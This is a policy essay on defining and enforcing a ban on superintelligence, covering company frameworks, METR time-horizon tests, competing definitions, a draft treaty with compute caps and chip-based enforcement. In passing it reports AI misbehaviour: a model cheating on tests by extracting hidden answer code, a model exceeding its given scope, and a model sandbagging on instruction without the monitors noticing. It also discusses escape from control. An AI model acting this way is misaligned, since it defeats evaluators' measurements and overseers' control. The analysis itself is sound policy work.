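Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the levels at which compliance would have been hardest. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of its safety targets became public goals instead of hard commitments. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes records an April clarification that the company remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it.

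Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

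These are serious reasons, because a company that pauses alone loses business and a competitor may build the dangerous model anyway. A statute would remove that objection within the country that passed it, because every developer there would have to stop at the same point. But if nobody knew how to build the safeguards, legislators would face the same choice as Anthropic, between an indefinite halt and a weaker rule.

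OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). No law required this, so a company can evidently stop a valuable product on safety grounds. But the reported reason was the model's behaviour, not that it had crossed a new capability threshold. OpenAI's framework may still have obliged it to hold the model back, because its description of the Critical level includes protection against unauthorised actions. Managers might also have done so without any framework, since a product that exceeds its instructions is bad for business. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the decision doesn't prove that thresholds bind companies.

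### Three readings for one model

A law could tie a ban to a general measure of ability instead of a list of particular dangers. The best-known candidate is the time horizon developed by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

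GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tasks than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
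| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the tester discards those attempts. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first scoring rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

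METR regards none of its three figures as robust. If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, Sol would be legal under the usual method and illegal under the other two. Further calculation can't settle which is right, because when a model cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the work. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

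METR had measured an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more precisely, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, whereas the top of Sol's is almost 900 times the bottom when cheating attempts are excluded. This is partly because METR has too few long tasks. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set, and excluding Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

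Longer tasks are expensive to time because people have to do them first. In a hypothetical case where three programmers each spend 200 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing it costs $60,000, and timing 50 such tasks costs $3 million. The work takes at least five weeks, and developers may finish better models in that time. These sums are small by the industry's standards, so a well-funded regulator could afford them. Keeping the answers secret and the tasks free of loopholes might be harder than paying for the timing.

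The result also depends on the software used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in context. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher one matters more for a ban, because a model is dangerous if anyone can get a dangerous ability out of it.

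Testers can easily miss that higher figure. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, 20 independent attempts give it an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A law would have to specify how many attempts count, what tools the model may use and how much computing power it gets, and a developer could later allow more attempts, better tools and more computing power.

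### Watching for AI that speeds up AI

The threshold closest to superintelligence concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic applies it by checking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and whether a model could come close to replacing its researchers. It found neither for Mythos 5.1. The company specifies in its log that the doubling refers to the abilities of AI systems overall, so researchers writing code twice as fast would not be enough.

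However, a sustained doubling is a late signal. If Anthropic needed six months of data to be sure of one, the field would have made a year's progress at the old pace before anyone could declare the threshold crossed. Judging whether a model can replace researchers could give an earlier warning, but it is more subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, which concerned AI research. The blogger thezvi supported the model's release in *Claude Opus 4.6* but thought Anthropic's process for such decisions was "breaking down".

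### Independent tests, margins and the burden of proof

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that most of these failures come from letting companies examine themselves. Outside testing has advanced, as METR's work on Sol shows. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model with its restrictions removed and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

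*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger system, in which auditors would examine a company's computers, records and staff as well as its models, and would report at one of four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a small update to a model can make an audit misleading within days. An official body would license the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The proposal would also stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, as New Zealand's developers did with building certifiers.

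Auditors can check whether a company ran its tests honestly. They can't make an uncertain test precise, and for that supporters need a safety margin. The condition for vehicle-style tests during training also works with multiplication, which suits time horizons better:

limit × largest growth between tests × largest underestimate < dangerous level

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 500 hours and could double its horizon between tests. For Sol, the highest reading was about 24 times the lowest. A regulator that allows for an underestimate that large has to set the limit below 500 ÷ (2 × 24), or about 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer puts at roughly the same level as Sol's lowest reading, would already be illegal. Better tests would allow a much smaller margin. But Anthropic's first policy called for a margin to cover a sixfold increase in the scale of training,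 and in 2024 the company found that it could not confidently predict that margin.

The remaining option is to make developers prove that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI did a version of this when it tightened controls because it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic does it by treating its models as having CB-1 abilities. Suppose developers build 20 models, two of them dangerous, and tests clear 12 but leave eight in doubt, including the two dangerous ones. All eight would go ahead if the regulator had to prove danger, whereas requiring developers to prove safety would restrict all eight, six of them unnecessarily.

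Those six mistakes are tolerable when the consequence is an extra safeguard. OpenAI accepts that its monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and customers can put up with that. As with compute thresholds, mistakes are far more serious under a ban, and the number of doubtful cases seems to grow as models become more capable. A strict burden of proof could therefore turn into a general halt well before anyone built a superintelligence. Many supporters of a ban would welcome that, and others might accept it temporarily because it would give developers a commercial reason to pay for the long tasks and laboratory trials that are now lacking. The regulator would have to choose the tests, because developers would otherwise pay for easy ones.

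## The 2025 superintelligence statement: defining what is banned

AI companies' own frameworks allow them to build a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. In October 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and many others called for an outright ban on superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 70,000 people have since signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

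The ban would apply to development, so a company could break it long before it sold anything. The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all". If there were 100 cognitive tasks, a model that beat every human at 55 of them would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

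As a legal design, the proposal is a moratorium, a temporary ban that ends on a date or when a stated condition is met. The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions a minimum, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, instead described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

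### Who decides when the ban ends

The conditions resemble performance standards, since they specify a result and let developers prove safety however they like. But the first condition depends on what scientists believe, which is only a proxy for whether the technology is safe. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met, or what test they would use.

A legislature would have to choose which scientists count and how many must agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If "broad consensus" required nine researchers in ten to put that chance below 10 per cent, the 38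 per cent would have to fall to 10 per cent or less, and even then many people would hesitate to call the technology safe. AI companies could also influence such a survey because they employ many of the experts, but excluding their staff would remove the people who know most about the newest models.

Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems. Signatories seem to differ on how strong that evidence should be. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a much higher standard than Russell's call for adequate safety measures.

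Whether development "will be done safely" also depends on what people do. Scientists might agree that a control method works without believing that every company would use it. A legislature could deal with this by licensing only projects that use the approved method and keeping the ban for everyone else.

Public support is easier to measure, but the results depend on how the question is worded. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults taken shortly before the statement's launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

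The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of 1,007 likely American voters polled in June 2026 agreed that a company should have to prove it could control an AI smarter than people before building one. When the same voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, they preferred standards by 66 per cent to 21. The two answers are compatible, because that ban would have covered much more than superintelligence, but they show how a company that wanted the prohibition lifted could commission a poll with a favourably worded question. Support for banning a local data centre, for example, fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one without AI-specific rules.

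A legislature could fix the question in advance, or require a referendum or a parliamentary vote. It would also have to decide whose support counts, since a superintelligence built in one country could affect people everywhere.

### The 2023 letter: a pause above GPT-4

Unlike the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute's earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

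The 2023 pause would have halted frontier work immediately, whereas the 2025 ban concerns a system that does not yet exist. The pause used GPT-4 as its threshold, so people could compare a new model with an existing one and did not have to define superintelligence. But a model can be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at translation, and its developer would have needed to know before training whether the pause applied.

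The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) took up this complaint. It answered that total training compute was a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It also described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which could refer to the number of parameters. These readings can conflict. DeepSeek's V3 took less than a fifth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, but matched the leading American models of late 2024 on many tests. A limit on compute would have allowed it, though a limit on ability probably would not have.

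The proxy was easier to defend for a short pause than it would be for a lasting ban. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a fixed cap becomes only about 1.7 times looser after six months but 243 times looser after five years. The 2025 statement has no end date, so its supporters have a good reason to define the ban by the outcome it prohibits.

### The case for banning the result

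Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an outcome-based prohibition in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He is responding to AI executives who proposed in September 2026 to "pace" development. He thinks that moving more slowly towards superintelligence would not reduce the danger of extinction, and that governments should ban superintelligence itself while other AI development continues for science, defence and the economy.

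Such a ban describes what its supporters fear, which makes it easier for voters to understand and judges to interpret. Because it is defined by what a system can do, it also does not depend on how developers train AI today, though Miotti does not say this explicitly. A company that built a superintelligence with a thousandth of today's compute would break the ban but could stay under a cap on compute.

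In an essay for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti bases his case for enforcement on today's industry, in which a few companies supply the advanced chips and satellites can see the data centres. He warns that within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible. The ban would still apply, but inspectors might be unable to find the people breaking it. Even then it would have some effect, because researchers like to publish and companies need to attract investors, and both are difficult for an illegal project.

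The claim that other AI would stay lawful understates how much the ban would restrict. Nobody knows which training run would first produce a superintelligence, so a careful developer would have to stop well short of one. Scher and colleagues describe how the statement's ban could work in practice. Their agreement would limit training compute and some kinds of research, to halt progress before AI could automate AI research. Today's models would remain available, but many of their successors would not, including some that would never have become superintelligent.

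### Katalina Hernandez's objection

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticised outcome-based bans in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, published a month before the statement. She objects to defining what is banned as anything that could lead to human extinction, because the law would then take effect too late. She prefers rules like European data protection law, which lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data.

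Hernandez is right about a law that applies only after the catastrophe. But "could lead to" describes a risk, and courts can judge a risk before anyone is hurt, as they do when they convict a dangerous driver who hit nobody. The 2025 statement also defines superintelligence by ability, without mentioning extinction. When a reader replied that most proposed bans he knew of used compute or chips, Hernandez conceded that her claim was probably too broad and that she had seen outcome-based definitions mainly in campaigning. A weaker version of her point still holds, because an offence of having built a superintelligence cannot apply until somebody has built one.

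Her second objection is that vague lines make avoidance easier. She argues that multinational companies stay just within tax law while still doing perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to prevent. An AI ban that companies avoided to the same extent would be worthless. She also expects legislators to copy the EU AI Act, which prohibits selling and using certain systems but not developing them, and relies mainly on fines.

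Tax is an awkward example for her, because tax law is full of precise rules that advisers exploit by finding out exactly where each one stops. In 1995 the US Treasury introduced a general anti-abuse regulation, partly because taxpayers kept finding ways around specific rules. A lawyer in Tokyo replied to Hernandez that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous and penalises companies that break the spirit of the law. It publishes guidance but does not let companies exploit loopholes in it in bad faith. Hernandez worried that under such a system AI companies would move their most dangerous work abroad.

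Her data protection example also rests on a vague rule, because European law requires "appropriate" security. She reports that many data protection officers think large companies just weigh the fines against their profits. If they are right, the penalties are at least as much of a problem as the wording.

Her third argument is that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning precursors that inspectors can measure. She lists the quantities of plutonium and uranium that guide nuclear inspectors, tests with any nuclear yield, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. But the plutonium and uranium quantities are not legal limits. The missile figures come from an arrangement among exporting countries about what they will sell, and do not forbid anyone to own a missile.

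The central prohibition on nuclear weapons, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, is outcome-based. It forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons but does not define the term, and inspectors monitor nuclear materials. The nuclear example therefore supports a general ban backed by controls on measurable precursors, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But governments could leave "nuclear weapon" undefined because physicists already knew what one was. Superintelligence has no settled meaning, and that is a better argument for precision than the ones Hernandez draws from the treaties.

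### Punishing the attempt

Making it an offence to intentionally or recklessly try to build a superintelligence would address the complaint about timing, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the company was trying to build.

Suppose a company plans to build "a system that does most research better than our staff". Whether this counts as an attempt at superintelligence depends on whether the law says "most" or "essentially all" tasks, and whether it compares the system with the company's staff or with all humans. If the law is unclear, lawyers will reword the plan and the engineers can continue the same work. According to Miotti's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called his firm "a superintelligence research company". After a ban, few executives would say so in public, even if their engineers were still working on superintelligence.

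Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the company need not want the forbidden result. Prosecutors could use AI executives' public statements about the dangers as evidence that they knew of the risk. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. But that remark would not prove that he expected any particular model to be a superintelligence, and the court would still need a definition of the term.

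Hernandez prefers strict liability, under which the prosecution does not have to prove any state of mind. Strict liability makes a clear definition even more important, because otherwise a developer could commit the offence with no way of knowing it.

### Do vague terms matter?

The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem, given that the law uses them all the time. Craswell and Calfee, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, observe that regulators and courts often rely on words such as "reasonable" and "substantial". Hernandez answers that society survives if a court mistakes murder for manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AI.

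Her answer shows that mistakes would be serious, but not that a vague law would lead to more of them. Vagueness can make companies more cautious or less so. In this invented example, a developer can build a model with an ability of 60, 80 or 100, for a profit of $6 billion, $8 billion or $10 billion respectively. Legislators want nobody to go above 80, and the penalty for breaking the law is $5 billion.

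| Law | Chance of a penalty at 60, 80 and 100 | Expected profit ($ billion) | Developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0%, 0%, 100% | 6, 8, 5 | 80 |
| Somewhat vague | 0%, 50%, 100% | 6, 5.5, 5 | 60 |
| Very vague | 30%, 40%, 50% | 4.5, 6, 7.5 | 100 |

The developer's caution depends on how sharply the chance of punishment rises as the model becomes more dangerous. Under the somewhat vague law, the developer stays well within the limit, because a less able model is much less likely to lead to prosecution. Building a less able model reduces that risk only a little under the very vague law, so the developer might as well take the larger profit.

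A vague ban on superintelligence could therefore work if courts were sure to punish the most extreme projects and inspectors looked at those first. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) finds that greater uncertainty harms firms when enforcement targets larger departures from the law. AI companies in that position would have a reason to ask for clearer rules. But the extra caution also leads the developer in the example to give up a lawful model worth $2 billion more. And the vague law deters nobody if the profit from a forbidden model is far larger than the penalty.

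### Three definitions applied to one model

Campaigners and researchers define the forbidden system in at least three ways. The 2025 statement defines it by its intelligence relative to humans, as do Scher and colleagues, who write of AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Miotti defines it by its power. In his article he describes swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody can control, and in his essay he adds that they could overpower a country's security institutions. Hernandez would define it by a list of abilities. Her examples are copying itself without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and systematically deceiving people, though she does not offer them as a formal proposal.

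The statement's definition would almost certainly not ban GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged in September 2026 to have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. To be banned, a system would have to beat the best human at nearly everything, and Astra with standard software still fell well short of people on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Whether the press release's definition would ban it is less clear, because there is no agreed list of tasks for determining what counts as "most".

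Astra is also lawful under Miotti's definition, because OpenAI could still delay its release and choose who used its cyber abilities. Its success against well-protected software does suggest some of the power Miotti fears. His essay quotes an American general as saying that another model, Anthropic's Mythos, broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. But Miotti also reports that government restrictions led Anthropic to disable Mythos, which the company could not have done if the model were beyond human control.

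Hernandez's list might make Astra illegal. A model that can take over protected computers could probably use them to acquire more computing power. Astra also underperformed in tests when testers told it to, without the monitors noticing. The law would have to specify whether it bans models that are able to deceive or only those inclined to, and whether a model must have one of the listed abilities or all three to be banned.

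The next table adds three invented systems and assumes that any one ability on the list is enough.

| System | Relative intelligence | Power over humans | List of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Lawful | Lawful | Possibly banned |
| A machine that out-thinks everyone but runs on a sealed computer and only answers questions | Banned | Disputed | Lawful until it shows a listed ability |
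| A military hacking swarm that nobody can stop but that is poor at most other tasks | Lawful | Banned | Banned if it copies itself or seizes computers |
| A small program that spreads by itself between badly protected computers | Lawful | Lawful | Banned |

A definition based on relative intelligence fits the word "superintelligence" best, but a developer could evade it by leaving a model bad at a few things. If the law banned any system that beat all humans at 95 per cent of 1,000 tasks, a developer could neglect 60 unimportant tasks and stay at 94 per cent indefinitely, without giving up anything that made the model dangerous.

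Defining the ban by power is closer to what people fear, but the evidence is hard to obtain safely. Developers will claim that their off switch works, and the strongest evidence that a system can't be controlled is a failed attempt to control it. Hernandez's complaint about timing therefore applies better to Miotti's definition than to the statement's. Legislators could reduce the problem by banning systems that *could* escape control, but someone would still have to estimate how likely a system is to escape.

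A list gives inspectors something to test before that point, though the usual doubts about test results apply. But its drafters may choose the wrong items. Hernandez praised the former American ban on assault weapons for specifying models, features and magazine sizes. Another reader replied that much of that list concerned a gun's appearance, and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. An AI list could similarly ban a crude self-copying program and miss a system that excels at strategy. Drafters could add a general ban to cover whatever the list missed, but they would then have to choose between the other two definitions.

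One of Hernandez's readers suggested that the law forbid every system except those verifiably incapable of being dangerous. A model trained only on protein structures would be allowed. A critic objected that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would be a nuclear weapon until somebody proved otherwise. Legislators could avoid that absurdity by exempting whole classes of system in advance, but they would need evidence for each exemption. General assistants, which most AI customers use, would be the hardest to exempt.

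## Banning the inputs: a draft treaty and a data-centre moratorium

A ban on inputs avoids the argument over what counts as a superintelligence, because an inspector can count chips and operations without judging how intelligent the result is. Three recent proposals take this approach. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would limit training, chips and research. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would limit only computation and set the limit much higher. A bill in the US Congress would stop the construction of AI data centres.

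### A treaty with a ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the draft treaty in November 2025. Its first article forbids superintelligence "by any means", so the treaty is formally an outcome-based ban. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that ability. But the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

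| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the ceiling slightly below the compute that DeepSeek used for V3, to leave a margin for better training methods. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models and could retrain them with up to 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is enough for about 42 billion tokens (10²³ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹)). This could adapt the model to a new subject, but it is about a thousandth of the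 40 trillion tokens that might have been used to train it originally.

The middle band would involve far more supervision than any compute law now in force. A developer would have to show the treaty's technical agency all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A French company training a mid-sized model would need permission from two foreign governments. The agency could exempt whole activities, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

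### Finding the chips

To enforce the ceiling, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, and would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

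The next table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the ceiling and how hard Scher and colleagues expect it would be to find them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
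| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging | Second year |

The last date conflicts with the treaty's own 120-day deadline. Clusters of a few hundred chips are more dangerous than smaller ones, because satellites and electricity records might not reveal them and they could still produce a forbidden model within weeks. At the table's rate, 300 H100s would need 39 days.

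Scher and colleagues would look for such clusters through sales records, interviews with technicians, sting operations and whistleblowers. Sales records are little help in finding smuggled chips, and the researchers think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who gathered 1,000 of these chips, 1 per cent of the lower figure, in one hidden building could reach the ceiling in 12 days.

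At declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were only running existing models or doing other permitted work. They could rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. They could also fit slow cables between the chips, because training currently requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive inspections, although a government might well put a secret project there.

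A member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected member would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand a challenge inspection.

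The treaty relies on other checks to make up for this. The United States and China would keep using their own spies and satellites, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. As a last resort, a member could sabotage another country's AI hardware or attack it militarily, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues want such attacks to be rare, narrowly targeted and proportionate. A government acting on poor intelligence could still bomb a data centre that was complying with the treaty.

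### Why the treaty also limits research

Without limits on research, the rule about 16 chips would soon stop working. An unregistered group of 16 H100s now needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

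Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would shorten the two years to about 100 days with little warning. Researchers might also find a different way to build AI that needs few chips.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips and how to make them. The technical agency would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which are prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general capabilities.

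That boundary will be hard to draw. A better way to train a model on medical images may work equally well on everything else, and its inventor may not know this until somebody tries. The restriction on chip manufacturing could also hold back phones and laptops, because the same factories make their processors.

Critics can fairly object that such a treaty would require governments to police what scientists think about. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. They point out that since 1946 American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, and that biologists voluntarily gave up some genetic experiments in 1975. These examples show that such limits are possible, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the nuclear rule is compatible with free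 speech. Nuclear research also needs rare materials, whereas much AI research needs only a computer.

Enforcement would begin with publication and funding, on the assumption that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Officials would also interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly monitor a group of that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

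Imperfect enforcement could still be useful. If it slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 20 per cent a year, then after three years the 16 chips would need about 14 months instead of 27 days. The burden would fall on thousands of researchers who would have had no part in building a superintelligence but would have to accept official interviews or change fields.

### Who may change the numbers

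The head of the technical agency could immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This procedure is much faster than adding a chemical to the lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

However, the United States and China would each have a veto. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against political pressure to relax the limits, but either country could also stop the agency from tightening them. If the two disagreed, the old limits would stay in force while better methods gradually made them less effective. The research limits only partly solve this problem, because the same two governments also control what those limits cover.

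### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent superintelligence without banning research in general. He sets out his plan in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the treaty's ceiling, and the speed at which an AI system may run at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

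The speed limit addresses a gap in ordinary compute thresholds, which apply only to training. A developer with enough chips could run a trained model extremely fast or connect many copies into one system, and that system might do things a single copy could not.

Aguirre's limit is high, though, at roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token could in theory produce 50 million tokens a second within the limit. If a person thinks at ten tokens a second, that is as much as five million people would produce. Aguirre accepts that caps this high would not stop AI with broadly human abilities from disrupting society. He would therefore add strict liability and licences for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality.

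Aguirre's plan would restrict far less lawful work than the treaty, and he argues that governments could verify it by dealing with a handful of large companies. But developers could still look for ways to get more capability out of 10²⁷ operations, and he admits that better methods might force governments to lower the cap or make it irrelevant. As chips get faster, the rules would also cover ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips.

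### What hardware can and cannot prove

Aguirre would build enforcement into the chips. Phones can already block unapproved operating systems, and manufacturers could similarly make AI chips that work only in certain places or connect only to approved chips. A chip could also stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence. He thinks current chips contain the hardware for a first version.

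Ansari assessed 20 such mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. These include counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, and built-in enforcement. Ansari compares three designs for the counter:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the performance counters already in H100s | Cheapest, since the hardware exists | Engineers designed them for debugging, and users can reach them through the chip's built-in software |
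| Spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops part of it without a valid licence | An attacker must defeat many blocks, which take up less than 1 per cent of the chip | The blocks are physically exposed |
| Put a separate processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip | Easier to protect | One successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip |

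Adapting the existing counters could work for domestic laws, where most companies would cooperate. It would be a poor way to check a hostile government, so Aguirre may be right about a first version for companies while Ansari is right about treaties. Ansari thinks it would be enough for inspectors to see that somebody had interfered with the hardware, as nuclear inspectors can with their seals, even if the hardware could be broken.

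Until such hardware exists, regulators have to rely on billing records, power meters and software that detects training. These cannot prove what a developer determined to cheat has run, and the software becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers. Hardware checks also cannot find chips whose location is unknown. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues propose using human inspectors, at least until better chips are widespread.

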